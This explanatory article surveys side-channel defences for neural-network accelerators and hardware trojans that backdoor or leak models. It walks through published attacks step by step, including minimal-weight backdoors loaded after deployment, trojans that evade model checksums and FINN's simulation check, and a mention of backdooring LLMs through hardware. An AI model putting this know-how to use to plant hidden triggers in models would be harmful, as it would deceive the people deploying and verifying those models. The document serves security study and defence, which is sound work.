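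An optional integrity mode on newer Intel processors can help against devices like Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues say that no update can repair the deterministic encryption on current processors. Intel's earlier design for desktop processors did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, whereas the server design handles 1 TB. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), in *BadRAM*, identify two thorough solutions. One is stronger encryption, which Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned, and the other is to build memory into the processor's package, which limits the amount of memory. For now, some services check that a server is in a trusted datacentre before sending it secrets. This keeps out strangers with their own hardware, but the customer has to trust the datacentre's staff again.

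### Splitting secrets into random shares

Memory encryption doesn't prevent attackers from measuring a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions to learn about its data, because the chip has to decrypt the data before computing with them. Masking makes those measurements less useful. The chip splits each secret value into random parts, called shares, and computes on each separately. With two shares, neither share by itself reveals anything about the value.

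Suppose the chip counts from 0 to 15 and then starts again at 0, so 9 + 11 gives 4 instead of 20. To mask an input of 4, it picks a random first share, say 9, and sets the second to 11. Next time it might use 2 and 2, or 15 and 5. The table shows the neuron with weights 2, −1 and 3 from the earlier examples.

| | Real value | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
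| Input 2 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Total after weighting | 6 | 13 | 9 |

The two totals, 13 and 9, add up to 22, which becomes 6, the correct answer. But the chip never held the running totals 8, 3 and 6 that an attacker would predict in correlation power analysis. With new random shares for each run, the attacker can no longer use a guess at a weight to predict the power use of either half. An attacker who can combine measurements of both shares may still succeed, so some designs use three or more shares.

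Multiplying by a weight and adding are linear, so the chip can do them on each share separately, which roughly doubles the work. ReLU is harder because it depends on whether the real total is negative. In this number system, 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1, so the shares 13 and 9 look like −3 and −7. If the chip applied ReLU to each share, it would get 0 and 0, which add up to 0 instead of 6.

The chip has to find the sign using both shares without ever adding them together. Designers usually convert the shares into a form in which each bit is split in two: a bit a becomes a₁ and a₂, and a is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Even a simple AND gate then becomes complicated:

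a AND b = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

Here a₁b₁ means a₁ AND b₁, and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One AND gate has become four, and the circuit needs fresh random bits so that the partial results don't reveal a or b. Finding a sign takes many such gates, and the chip must repeat the work for every neuron.

Lee and colleagues describe an accelerator chip that masks data with three shares. Masking its multiply-and-add circuits in the standard way would have raised its energy use 37.9 times. The designers reduced this to 5.5 times, with 64% more chip area, partly by allowing only powers of two as weights. Multiplying a binary number by 4 moves its digits two places to the left, which the chip can do to each share separately. The restriction barely affected accuracy in applications like detecting irregular heartbeats. Lee and colleagues don't expect these figures to hold for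 large networks with floating-point numbers.

### Protecting a chip that is already on sale

Masking requires a new circuit, so the owner of an ordinary Edge TPU can't use it. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian and colleagues changed the network instead. They trained several versions of each layer with different weights, so that any combination of versions gives accurate answers. The device picks a version of each layer at random for every input, so an attacker who averages many traces is averaging over different weights.

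The Edge TPU can't follow an instruction like "if the random number is 2, use version 2". For convolution layers, it computes every version and multiplies all but one of the results by zero, which is a large part of why the defence is slow.

The researchers measured leakage with a standard statistical test that compares traces recorded with one fixed input and traces recorded with random inputs:

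t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

For each group, μ is the average measurement, σ² is the variance and N is the number of traces. By convention, a score above 4.5 indicates a detectable leak. Switching between versions of the weights increases the variance, which lowers the score.

In a small network that reads digits, using two versions of each layer cut the highest leakage score in the second layer from 312 to 101, but in the first layer only from 155 to 152. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker would need about 9.5 times as many traces to bring the second layer's score back to 312. The researchers attribute the small drop in the first layer to leakage from the inputs, which the defence doesn't protect.

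With eight versions and a stronger push to keep them different, most of the second layer scored below 4.5, but the first layer still reached 42. That test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000. A leak that scored 4.5 would score about 10 with 100,000 traces, so an attacker who collected more traces might still detect it. The test measures how detectable a leak is, not how many weights an attacker could recover.

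Inference took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. On EfficientNet, a larger image network, the researchers protected only the first two layers, with three versions of each, and inference time still rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds.

### Shuffling, fault sensors, ports and packaging

Shuffling randomises the order of the calculations. In a sum of nine products, the attacker will then find a given product at the expected moment in only one trace out of nine, on average. Some designs also vary which arithmetic unit does each calculation, to confuse an attacker with a small probe. Lee and colleagues report that many defences of this kind, including masking, at least double area and power use. Shuffling also relies on the chip computing one product after another, so it is poorly suited to highly parallel accelerators.

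Designers can add a small encryption circuit as a sensor to detect glitches in the clock or power supply. The circuit repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a known value, and the chip stops if the value comes back wrong. One such sensor added 5.9% to the chip's area and caught all three million clock glitches and 100,000 electromagnetic pulses in a test. It could still miss a laser aimed precisely at another part of the chip.

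Disabling test ports blocks attacks that read intermediate results through them. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs disable their test port and the counters that engineers use to measure performance, which makes software harder to debug and tune. Disabling these does not stop an attacker who measures the chip's emissions from outside.

Stacking memory inside the chip's package removes the exposed wires that an interposer needs. Gu and colleagues add that the dense wiring and protective layers of a modern GPU package make it hard to open without destroying the chip. But electromagnetic signals pass through packaging, and Kurian and colleagues measured them on the Edge TPU after removing only its cooling fan.

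### Chips altered before delivery

All these defences assume that the manufacturer built the chip as designed. Memory encryption can't stop a trojan that changes a weight on its way into the multiplier, because by then the chip has decrypted the weight and checked its hash. Masking may not stop a trojan from leaking a secret either, since an attacker who can add wires to the chip can connect them to both shares.

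Attestation confirms that the chip holds a genuine key and runs approved firmware, so it doesn't reveal a trojan in the arithmetic circuits that affects neither. Disabled test ports and packaging that is hard to open may even help hide the trojan, because they also make it harder for customers to inspect the chip.

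## How can a hardware trojan change a network's output?

A trojan can change a network's answer by altering a few numbers while the chip computes, without touching the stored weights. Clements and Lao (2018) were the first to propose this, in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*. They assume an attacker in the supply chain of a chip with a trained network built permanently into its circuits. The attacker therefore knows the network's architecture and every weight, and lacks only the training and test data. Clements and Lao call this grey-box knowledge, but it is usually called white-box access.

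The attacker picks an input as the trigger and calculates the values that one layer of the network would receive from it. A circuit added to that layer detects those values. The attacker then looks for the smallest set of neurons whose outputs must change to produce a wrong answer, using a method adapted from the search for adversarial examples. When the trigger arrives, the trojan changes those outputs, and the error passes to the later layers.

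Suppose the neuron with weights 2, −1 and 3 is in the chosen layer. It gives 6 for the inputs 4, 5 and 1. A second neuron gives 5, and the network calculates the scores of two classes from the pair:

score A = 2 × 6 + 5 = 17

score B = 6 + 2 × 5 = 16

The network picks A. If a trojan triggered by the inputs 4, 5 and 1 replaces the 6 with 0, the scores change to 5 and 10 and the network picks B. If the inputs are 4, 5 and 2, the trojan stays inactive and the neuron outputs its normal 9.

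Clements and Lao tested the idea in software on two seven-layer networks, one that read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one that sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). In every test, at least 95% of triggers worked, and the networks' predictions on ordinary test images did not change. In the fifth layer of the digit network, causing any wrong answer required altering an average of 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons, or about two. Forcing a specified answer took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons, according to the detailed results, although the paper's abstract gives 0.03% for this case. The figures in the detailed results are for triggers that look like ordinary images. Triggers made from random patterns often required altering fewer neurons, but a person could notice the patterns.

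The researchers only sketched the circuits, and counting neurons can understate the side effects on a real accelerator, where one multiply-and-add unit usually serves many neurons in turn. Clements and Lao (2022) point out in *DeepHardMark* that a change to one hardware block affects every calculation that runs on it. This later work uses the same mechanism to help designers prove that a pirated chip contains their work. The marked accelerator gives an unexpected answer only when it runs the designer's secret network on a secret input. An ordinary image classifier lost only 0.009% of its accuracy on the marked hardware.

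### Insertion point, trigger and payload

Almost any party that handles a chip's design could insert a trojan. The vendor of an IP core can hide one in its own product. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for a memory controller. Someone who tampers with the design software can make it add the trojan automatically, as in *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026). A foundry can alter the layout or misuse a security feature of the chip. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied a foundry that activates surplus chips with a carefully chosen wrong key.

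Most trojans stay inactive until triggered, but some sabotage needs no trigger circuit. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes a wiring change that makes a chip wear out early.

A trojan's payload can make the network give a wrong answer, force a specific wrong answer or leak information. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues designed a trojan that exposes the network's weights through the chip's power use (*Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*).

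| Trojan | Who inserts it | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | foundry or IP vendor | one chosen input | any wrong answer, or a chosen one |
| Hu and colleagues | vendor of the memory controller | image with a repeating pattern | any wrong answer, or a chosen one |
| Heidary and Joardar | foundry or IP vendor | none, only years of use | growing errors in arithmetic |
| Xu and colleagues | foundry, when activating the chip | any input of a chosen class | wrong answers for that class |
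| Ahmed and colleagues | someone who controls the design software | counter | altered class scores |
| Wu and colleagues | designer, IP vendor or foundry | pattern of pixels | leaked weights |

Other trojans receive their instructions only after deployment or rely on a model that the attacker has also altered. *HAMLOCK* takes the second approach, and *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extends it to language models. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an earlier design of this kind by Li and colleagues, in which the attacker trains part of the network to misbehave and a switch in the hardware controls that part's output.

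### A trojan in the memory path

The attacker in the 2018 proposal must know the whole network. Hu and colleagues designed a trojan for an attacker who doesn't know the model and supplies only the memory controller, the circuit that manages traffic between the accelerator and its external memory. This attacker also can't alter the software that prepares the model for the chip.

Every input image passes through the controller, but images make up less than 1% of the data it reads. The trojan locates them from the pattern of reads and writes. An image network usually ends with a fully connected layer, for which the chip reads many weights and writes few results. The first layer has few weights and many results, so a sudden drop in the ratio of reads to writes means that the chip has started on a new image. For example, if the chip reads four million numbers and writes 1,000 for the last layer,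 the ratio is 4,000. If it then reads 150,000 and writes 300,000 for the first layer, the ratio drops to 0.5.

The trigger must still be recognisable after a camera has added noise and software has cropped or resized the picture. The researchers therefore used a fractal, a shape made up of smaller copies of itself. The chip reads an image in small pieces, and the trojan counts how many of them look alike. It detected nearly all trigger images after light processing, and 91% after heavy cropping, rotation and blurring combined. The simplest version also reacted to 0.02% of the 1.28 million ordinary photographs in the ImageNet dataset, while a version with a second check reacted to none of them.

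One payload sets random intermediate results to 0 as the chip writes them to memory. Zeroing 30% of the results of the convolution layers reduced the accuracy of ResNet34, an image network, by 95%.

The other payload is meant to make the network output a chosen class. The trojan stores a 16-by-16-pixel patch designed to push networks towards that class, places it in the input image and blanks out the area around it. The four networks that the researchers used to design the patches output the chosen class more than 80% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. Four other networks did so more than 60% of the time. Without the blanking, the rate was less than 2%. The four other networks all came from families that the researchers had already used in designing the patches, so a very different network might be harder to fool.

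The version that forces a chosen answer would take up about 0.00065% of a chip the size of Google's first TPU. Hu and colleagues simulated the attack in software and estimated the circuit's size with design tools, but did not manufacture it. The trojan must also be able to read the pixels, so it can't recognise its trigger if the chip encrypts data before passing them to the memory controller.

### Why a foundry must first understand the layout

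A foundry's engineers can easily convert a chip's layout into a netlist, but the netlist doesn't show which wires carry a weight, a class score or a control signal. The attacker has to find the right wires, fit extra gates into the space around them and keep the chip running at full speed.

Pagliarini, Aikata and colleagues (2024), in *REPQC*, showed that software can do much of this work. They studied accelerators for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, rather than accelerators for neural networks. These accelerators all contain a hash function called Keccak, which holds 1,600 bits and mixes them repeatedly. Each new bit depends on 33 of the old ones, a pattern of connections that most other circuits don't have. Their tool searches the netlist for this pattern, then for the register that feeds data into Keccak, because part of the secret key passes through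 that register.

The researchers tried the tool on seven designs, four of which were variants of one accelerator. It found all of the Keccak bits in every design, usually with a few false candidates. In the main design, it returned 1,603 candidates for the 1,600 bits. It returned no false candidates for a design that used masking, because masking made the circuit's structure more regular.

Analyzing the largest design, which had 49,368 one-bit registers, took about two minutes. The quick method of finding the input register was unreliable because that design contained several copies of Keccak. An attacker would need a slower method. Pagliarini and colleagues are confident that an attacker can find Keccak's internal bits in an unknown netlist, but less confident about finding its input.

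The team then inserted a trojan that leaks the key through the chip's power use. They used an ordinary feature of chip design software that lets engineers make last-minute repairs to a layout. Inserting the largest version took 73 seconds and increased the share of the layout filled with circuitry by 0.19 percentage points, without slowing the chip. The layouts were complete but never manufactured.

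An IP vendor could add the same trojan without reverse engineering anything, but its customer could then check the code by simulating it or tracing how secrets move through it. Those checks happen before fabrication, so they can't catch a trojan added at the foundry. According to Pagliarini and colleagues, only a physical inspection of the chip is sure to find that kind of trojan.

It isn't clear how well such a tool would work on neural network accelerators. An attacker knows Keccak's structure in advance because it is a public standard, but accelerators share no equivalent block. Finding a multiplier also doesn't reveal which weight will pass through it, or when.

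An attacker can make the wiring change that Heidary and Joardar describe without knowing the weights. The order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter, so an adder gives the same result for 1 + 1 + 0 as for 1 + 0 + 1, and an attacker can swap two of its input wires without causing an error. But the swap changes which transistors wear out first, because one common type ages while its input is 0. If one wire carries a 0 for 90% of the time and another for 50%, swapping them moves the extra wear to a different transistor.

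The attacker uses such swaps to concentrate the wear on the slowest paths through a multiplier. The ageing transistors switch more and more slowly until some results arrive too late for the clock pulse, as in a clock glitch. The chip passes its factory tests because every answer is correct at first.

In simulations, accuracy fell by up to 64% over four years. The average loss was 51% for convolutional networks, 26% for networks that process graphs and 14% for transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. The attack adds almost no circuitry, but the attacker has to find the slowest paths and can't choose when the errors start or which wrong answers they cause.

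### How a lock against piracy became an opening

Logic locking is meant to stop a foundry that has a chip's layout from secretly making and selling extra chips. The designer adds gates that work properly only with a secret key, and loads the key after manufacture. With a wrong key, part of the circuit produces wrong outputs.

Attackers learned to work out the key by comparing a locked netlist with a working chip bought on the open market. They choose an input on which the possible keys give different outputs, then rule out every key whose output differs from the chip's. The attack is fast when each wrong key causes many errors, because each comparison then rules out many keys. Designers responded with locks in which each wrong key gives wrong outputs for very few inputs. In some schemes, a wrong k-bit key affects only one input in 2ᵏ, which is one in 65,536 for a 16-bit key.

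That made the key harder to find, but it also meant that a chip with a wrong key fails on only a few inputs, which depend on the key. A backdoor behaves much like this, so Xu and colleagues asked whether a foundry could search for a "trojan key", a wrong key that causes failures useful to an attacker.

Suppose a locked neuron usually outputs about 9 for pictures of one class and less than 5 for all the others. A wrong key that corrupts values between 8 and 10 will mostly damage the answers for that class. The foundry can load this key into its surplus chips and sell them on the grey market. The designer's customers are unaffected because their chips have the correct key.

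The attacker finds the trojan key by training it as if it were one of the network's weights, while keeping the real weights fixed. The attacker needs the locked netlist, example inputs and a working chip whose test circuitry still gives access to the neurons' inputs and outputs, but doesn't need to know the real weights. The attacker or someone else must also be able to load the model onto the surplus chips.

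Xu and colleagues simulated the attack on three image networks, each with one locked neuron. In the largest, ResNeXt29, accuracy fell by an average of 74 percentage points on the chosen class and by 1.7 on the other classes. The attack was less precise on a small network that read digits. Targeting the digit 1 lowered accuracy on it by 37.4 points, but also lowered accuracy on the digit 9 by 22.

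The attacker could not make the network give a particular wrong answer. Attempts to do so made the chosen answer only 1.15 percentage points more likely on average. The key determines which values the lock corrupts, but not by how much. The trigger is also easy to discover because it is a whole class of ordinary inputs, so anyone who tests the finished chip on each class separately will see that one fails.

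### A trojan added by the design software

The FINN framework turns a trained network into an accelerator automatically. Ahmed and colleagues altered FINN to add a trojan to the accelerators it generates. Their attacker might be a dishonest employee or someone who has compromised part of the software. The attacker doesn't need the trained model or its training data, and the model file stays unchanged.

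The trojan sits in the last layer, which calculates a score for each class, and changes the scores before the chip picks the highest. Its payload can add a large number to one class's score, subtract a large number from it, or swap the scores of two classes. A counter triggers the payload either on every Nth input (periodic mode) or on the Nth input and all later ones (persistent mode).

The researchers ran all six combinations on a PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board, with N set to 5. They used one network for handwritten digits and one for small photographs, both with ten classes and quantized to one bit per weight.

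| Payload | Digits, periodic | Digits, persistent | Photographs, periodic | Photographs, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96% | 92.96% | 84.19% | 84.19% |
| Add to one score | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Subtract from one score | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% |

These accuracies are close to those expected from simple arithmetic. Adding to the score of class 3 makes the network output "3" every time, which is right for about one image in ten. If this happens on every fifth input, the expected accuracy for digits is 0.8 × 92.96 + 0.2 × 10.12 = 76.4%, close to the measured 76.20%. Swapping two scores affects only two of the ten classes, so the persistent version loses about a fifth of the correct answers. Subtracting from one score affects one class and loses about a tenth.

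FINN can check an accelerator by simulating it and comparing its output with the expected one. But the check uses a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches 5, and even this crude trigger went undetected. With the trojan, the accelerators ran at nearly normal speed, and their power use stayed within 11 milliwatts of normal. The trojan increased the FPGA's use of basic logic by up to 6.71% for the digit network and 2.50% for the larger photograph network.

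Running several inputs in a row without a reset would catch a trojan with N set to 5, as would an ordinary accuracy test on the finished board. An attacker could get past a 10,000-image test by setting N above 10,000. The trojan would then stay inactive until the device had been in use for a while, but the attacker still couldn't choose which input it affects. Ahmed and colleagues left input-specific triggers for later work and did not test whether specialised trojan detectors would find their circuit.

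### Trojans that leak the network

A trojan can also help an attacker steal the network. Researchers have inserted one into the Versatile Tensor Accelerator, a design for FPGAs. The trojan monitors memory transactions and sends the information out through a serial port, so the attacker can work out the network's structure without probing the wires to the memory.

Wu and colleagues' trojan leaks the weights of an analogue accelerator. This kind of chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which measures how easily current flows through it. Each input is a voltage, and the current through a cell is the voltage multiplied by the conductance. The currents from many cells join on one wire, so the total is a dot product. For example, with voltages of 4 and 1 and conductances of 2 and 3, the total current is 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11.

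The trojan silences all but one neuron when the input contains a certain pattern of pixels, which lets the attacker measure one weight at a time. The attacker then sends an image that activates a single memory cell, measures the chip's power use and compares it with reference measurements to identify the weight. The attacker can copy the network by repeating this for each cell.

The person who inserts the trojan doesn't need to know the weights. An accomplice who knows the trigger and the network's structure can buy a finished device and extract the weights from it. In simulations of a small network that recognizes digits, with 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs, the attack usually recovered more than 90% of the weights. The result depended on the precision of the circuit that converts currents into digital numbers. For one type of memory, the attack recovered 64.1% of the weights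 with a coarse converter and 97.1% with a converter that was two bits more precise.

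## How can a trojan be planted before the target model exists?

Clements and Lao's trojan works against one particular network, so whoever inserts it needs that network's weights before the chip is made, and attackers will rarely have them. A car maker might buy an accelerator designed two years earlier, train a traffic-sign network for it, and replace that network in the next software update. A circuit fixed in silicon to alter certain weights of the old network would have a useless or random effect on the new one.

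Warnecke and colleagues proposed choosing the trojan's target after manufacture in *Evil from Within*, which they first posted in 2023, presented at the security conference ACSAC in 2024 and revised in 2025. When the chip leaves the factory, the trojan contains only the mechanism for replacing a few weights. Once the chip is in use, an attacker specifies which weights to replace and their new values.

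### From a dormant trojan to a wrong answer

The attack has four stages. In the first, an attacker with access to the accelerator's design adds a small memory, logic that recognises the weights to be replaced, and a hidden way to write to the trojan after the chip is sold. The memory is still empty at this stage, so the accelerator processes every input correctly and a tester can't trigger the trojan by chance.

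The second stage begins after deployment. The attacker obtains the trained model, for example by extracting it from a device, and computes a version with a backdoor. The trojan needs only the short list of weights that differ between the two versions.

In the third stage, the attacker converts the new weights to the accelerator's number format and loads them into the trojan. For a car, Warnecke and colleagues suggest loading them through an over-the-air update or during a visit to a workshop.

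The fourth stage is ordinary use. The accelerator loads the weights piece by piece and has no record of which network or layer they belong to, so the trojan identifies its target weights by their memory addresses. It replaces them on their way into the chip's own memory, before the calculation starts.

From then on, the chip uses the altered weights for every image. The altered network still recognises a normal stop sign, but it usually classifies a stop sign with the trigger on it as a right-of-way sign. The network itself reacts to the trigger, so the trojan's circuit never examines the image. The circuit that Hu and colleagues put in a memory controller, by contrast, had to find a fractal among the pixels.

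Warnecke and colleagues write that the trojan stays inactive when the chip runs any other model. But the version they describe checks addresses, not weights, so it would presumably also overwrite some of the weights of a different network stored at the same addresses. If an update moved the target weights elsewhere in memory, the trojan would probably miss them.

### Why checksums on the model still pass

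A checksum on the model file covers only the stored weights. Suppose the file contains just 2, −1 and 3, and the checksum is their sum, 4. The owner's software gets 4 and accepts the file. If the trojan then changes the 3 to −3 as it enters the chip, the chip uses weights that add up to −2, but no software calculates that sum.

The model would also pass a cryptographic hash or digital signature check, because the file and the copy in external memory are both genuine. Software that searches the weights for signs of a backdoor would not find the trojan, because the weights it searches are clean.

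### Finding a backdoor that changes few weights

Every weight the trojan replaces takes up memory on the chip, and weights scattered across the network require more logic to find. The attacker therefore wants a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. Warnecke and colleagues call this a minimal backdoor and write the task as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₀

subject to f(x; w + δ) = "stop" and f(x + T; w + δ) = "right of way", for every image x in F

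Here w is the original weights, δ is the changes to them, and ‖δ‖₀ is the number of nonzero changes. F is a set of stop-sign images, T is the trigger, and f is the network's answer. The first condition keeps the normal answer, and the second switches it when the trigger appears.

The two-class example from the previous section shows how a single change can be enough. Two neurons with outputs 6 and 5 gave class A a score of 17 and class B a score of 16. Suppose A is "stop", B is "right of way", and a third neuron outputs 0 for a normal stop sign and 8 when the trigger is present. This neuron feeds into both scores with a weight of 1, until the attacker changes its weight in the right-of-way score to 2.

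| Weights | Trigger | Stop score | Right-of-way score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | absent | 17 | 16 | stop |
| Original | present | 25 | 24 | stop |
| One changed | absent | 17 | 16 | stop |
| One changed | present | 25 | 32 | right of way |

The change has no effect on the normal image because the third neuron's output is 0. In a real network, few neurons are inactive for every normal image and active for every image with the trigger. The researchers looked for the neuron that the trigger could influence most, designed the trigger to activate it strongly, and changed only the network's final layer.

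Even in that layer, the exact problem is far too large to solve by trying every possibility. The traffic-sign network's final layer has about 44,000 weights, and there are roughly 6 × 10²⁸ ways to choose seven of them, before considering any new values. The researchers instead retrained the layer to minimise a sum:

error on normal stop signs + error on stop signs with the trigger + λ × penalty on δ

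The number λ sets how strongly the penalty discourages changes. If it is too high, the backdoor stays small but works less often.

Both conditions in the original problem concern only stop signs, so neither directly protects the network's answers for other signs. The researchers checked this afterwards and found that, with the penalty they eventually chose, the network's overall accuracy fell by at most 0.21 percentage points.

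They assumed that the attacker has no access to the training data. For the traffic signs, they took 30 photographs of stop signs in their own city. For a face-recognition network, they generated images that the network assigned to the right person.

A larger trigger made the task easier. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive bounds that help explain why. For a change to the final layer, their general bound becomes:

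size of the change ≥ m / (√2 × ‖z‖)

Here m is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, and ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the neuron outputs entering the layer. In the example, the lead with the trigger present is 25 − 24 = 1, and the outputs 6, 5 and 8 give ‖z‖ = √125, or about 11.2. The size of the change must therefore be at least 0.063. If the trigger drove the third neuron to 80 instead of 8, the minimum would drop to about 0.009. A larger trigger can excite neurons more strongly, so smaller changes to the weights may be enough.

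The bound measures the total size of the changes, not how many weights change. In the example, the smallest possible change would be spread over all six weights, while changing only one weight requires a change of at least 0.125. An attacker who wants to alter few weights must usually alter each one by more, which causes problems when the network is quantized.

### The conflict with quantization

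A simple quantizer sets its step from the largest weight in a layer. If that weight is 1.27 and the stored integers go up to 127, the step is 0.01, and the chip stores a weight of 0.74 as 74 and one of −0.30 as −30. If a backdoor raises one weight from 0.10 to 2.54, the step doubles to 0.02, and the chip stores 0.74 as 37 and −0.30 as −15. Changing that one weight therefore changes nearly every stored number in the layer.

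The trojan would then have to replace almost the whole layer. The attacker therefore cares about how many stored values differ after quantization, which depends on the penalty used in training.

Warnecke and colleagues compared three penalties. The first counts the changed weights (L⁰), the second adds up the sizes of the changes (L¹), and the third takes the square root of the sum of their squares (L²). Changing one weight by 3 gives a count penalty of 1, a size penalty of 3 and a squares penalty of 3. Changing three weights by 1 each gives a count penalty of 3, a size penalty of 3 and a squares penalty of about 1.7. The count penalty therefore favours a few large changes, the squares penalty favours many small ones, and the size penalty falls between them, producing changes that are few but not extreme.

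The researchers tested the penalties on VGG-16, an image network, and counted how many weights had to change for the backdoor to work on 90% of images with the trigger. They also tested an earlier method that did not try to keep that number low.

| Part of the image covered by the trigger | Earlier method | Count penalty, before quantization | Count penalty, after quantization | Size penalty | Squares penalty |
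|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 1,339 | 139 | 43,739 | 617 | 813 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 13 | 43,739 | 80 | 202 |
| 4.00% | 87 | 3 | 43,739 | 63 | 74 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 2 | 43,739 | 7 | 12 |

Quantization affected the number of changed weights only for the count penalty. With the largest trigger, that penalty produced a backdoor that changed two weights, but after quantization 43,739 stored values differed from the original. The size penalty required seven changes both before and after quantization, so the researchers used it for their trojan.

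The number of weights that must be changed varies greatly between networks. With the size penalty and a trigger covering 2.25% of the image, the attack changed 80 weights in VGG-16, 499 in VGG-19, 564 in VGG-13 and 654 in AlexNet, all trained on the same traffic signs. The last three networks have four times as many neurons feeding the final layer as VGG-16. On the face-recognition network, five changes were enough, though with a trigger covering about 7% of the image. The test on a chip used VGG-16 and the 6.25% trigger, the easiest of the traffic-sign cases.

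Quantization can also help an attacker. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a backdoor made by choosing how selected weights are rounded. With a step of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.7372 could be stored as either 73 or 74. That backdoor is in the quantized model file, however, so an inspector could examine it.

Backdoors have become much smaller since *Evil from Within* first appeared. *BridgeHammer (2026)* describes how successive attacks needed fewer flipped bits, down to one. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, showed that flipping one bit can be enough to backdoor a full-precision model. Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, did the same for quantized models, and their backdoors worked on 98.9% of attempts on average. These attacks change the stored model,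 so a checksum can expose them, but they suggest that a backdoor's size is no longer much of an obstacle to hiding it in a chip.

### The test on a commercial accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues put their trojan into the Xilinx DPU, the commercial accelerator core whose encryption they consider breakable, and ran it on an FPGA board. They used the DPU's largest configuration, which can perform up to 4,096 operations per clock cycle. The network classified 200×200-pixel images of traffic signs from a German dataset. The trigger was a 50×50-pixel patch, which covers 6.25% of an image.

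Quantization reduced the network's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49% before the attack. With the trojan active, accuracy stayed at about 94%, so an owner who expected some loss from quantization would have no reason to be suspicious.

The seven changes that had reached 90% success in the full-precision network worked less often on the chip. Quantization had rounded the new values of the changed weights, though it hadn't increased the number of changed weights. The researchers therefore added more changes. With 30 changes, the backdoor worked on 78.15% of images with the trigger, and beyond about 40 the success rate levelled off at 83%. They chose 30 as a good compromise between success rate and circuit size.

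The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by only 0.24% and added no clock cycles, so inference took no longer than before. But more than one in five of the altered stop signs did not produce the specific wrong answer the attack was meant to cause. The researchers also did not test whether the trojan would fool a car that sees the same sign in many video frames.

They also report that the 30 weights are 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this appears to be their share of the final layer alone. If 30 is 0.069%, the total is about 43,500, which is close to the 44,032 weights that connect the final layer's 1,024 input neurons to the 43 classes of sign. VGG-16's convolution layers alone contain about 14.7 million weights, so 30 weights are at most about 0.0002% of the whole network, and the published figure makes the backdoor look larger than it is.

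The experiment showed that the swap works on real hardware, but it simplified several other parts of the attack.

| Part of the attack | Plan | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the model | extract it from a deployed device | the researchers trained it themselves |
| Loading the new weights | use a hidden interface in the finished chip | load a new FPGA bitstream |
| Showing the trigger | put a patch on a real sign | use dataset images containing the patch |

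Preparing the weights for the chip also took some reverse engineering. Xilinx's software stores the weights in an undocumented format, and they reach the accelerator in a different order, so the researchers had to work out both. A real attacker would have to do the same for whatever software the target uses.

### Does the attack carry over to ASICs?

Warnecke and colleagues say their attack "carries easily over to ASICs". They argue that Google's TPU has a similar architecture to the DPU, so the same kind of circuit could be added to it. The comparison is reasonable to an extent, because the first TPU also fetches its weights from external memory and passes them through a queue on the chip, where a trojan could replace them before they reached the multipliers.

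The bitstream update is the weak point in this argument because it changes the trojan's memory by reconfiguring the FPGA, and an ASIC can't be reconfigured this way. An ASIC trojan would need memory that remains writable after manufacture and a concealed way to deliver the new weights. The researchers acknowledge that a trojan has to be programmable to be generally useful, but they left out a dedicated update mechanism because the FPGA didn't need one. The 0.24% overhead therefore doesn't include this mechanism, and the experiment didn't test how well it could be hidden.

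The supply-chain stage is also less necessary in the FPGA test than in the planned attack. Someone who can replace a device's bitstream can add the whole trojan at that point, as the researchers note, so they would not need an accomplice at the factory. A trojan that has to be in place before manufacture and wait for instructions makes most sense on an ASIC, which the researchers didn't build.

Other work makes an ASIC version of the trojan by Warnecke and colleagues credible, but its size, speed and reliability are unknown. Researchers have manufactured an ordinary processor with a working trojan of the kind a foundry could add, using empty space in the layout, though that trojan didn't have to store replacement weights. Ahmed and colleagues also cite an attack on accelerators generated by the design framework Gemmini, in which hidden instructions make the chip change bits of the model's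 parameters. Such instructions could in principle reach a finished chip through its normal software.

### The attacker needs access twice

An attacker who uses this method must get into the supply chain before the chip is made, and then reach the device, or the company that deploys its model, once the model exists. The attacker needs this later access to program the trojan, which does no harm until then. To attack a car, the attacker must also put the trigger in front of its camera.

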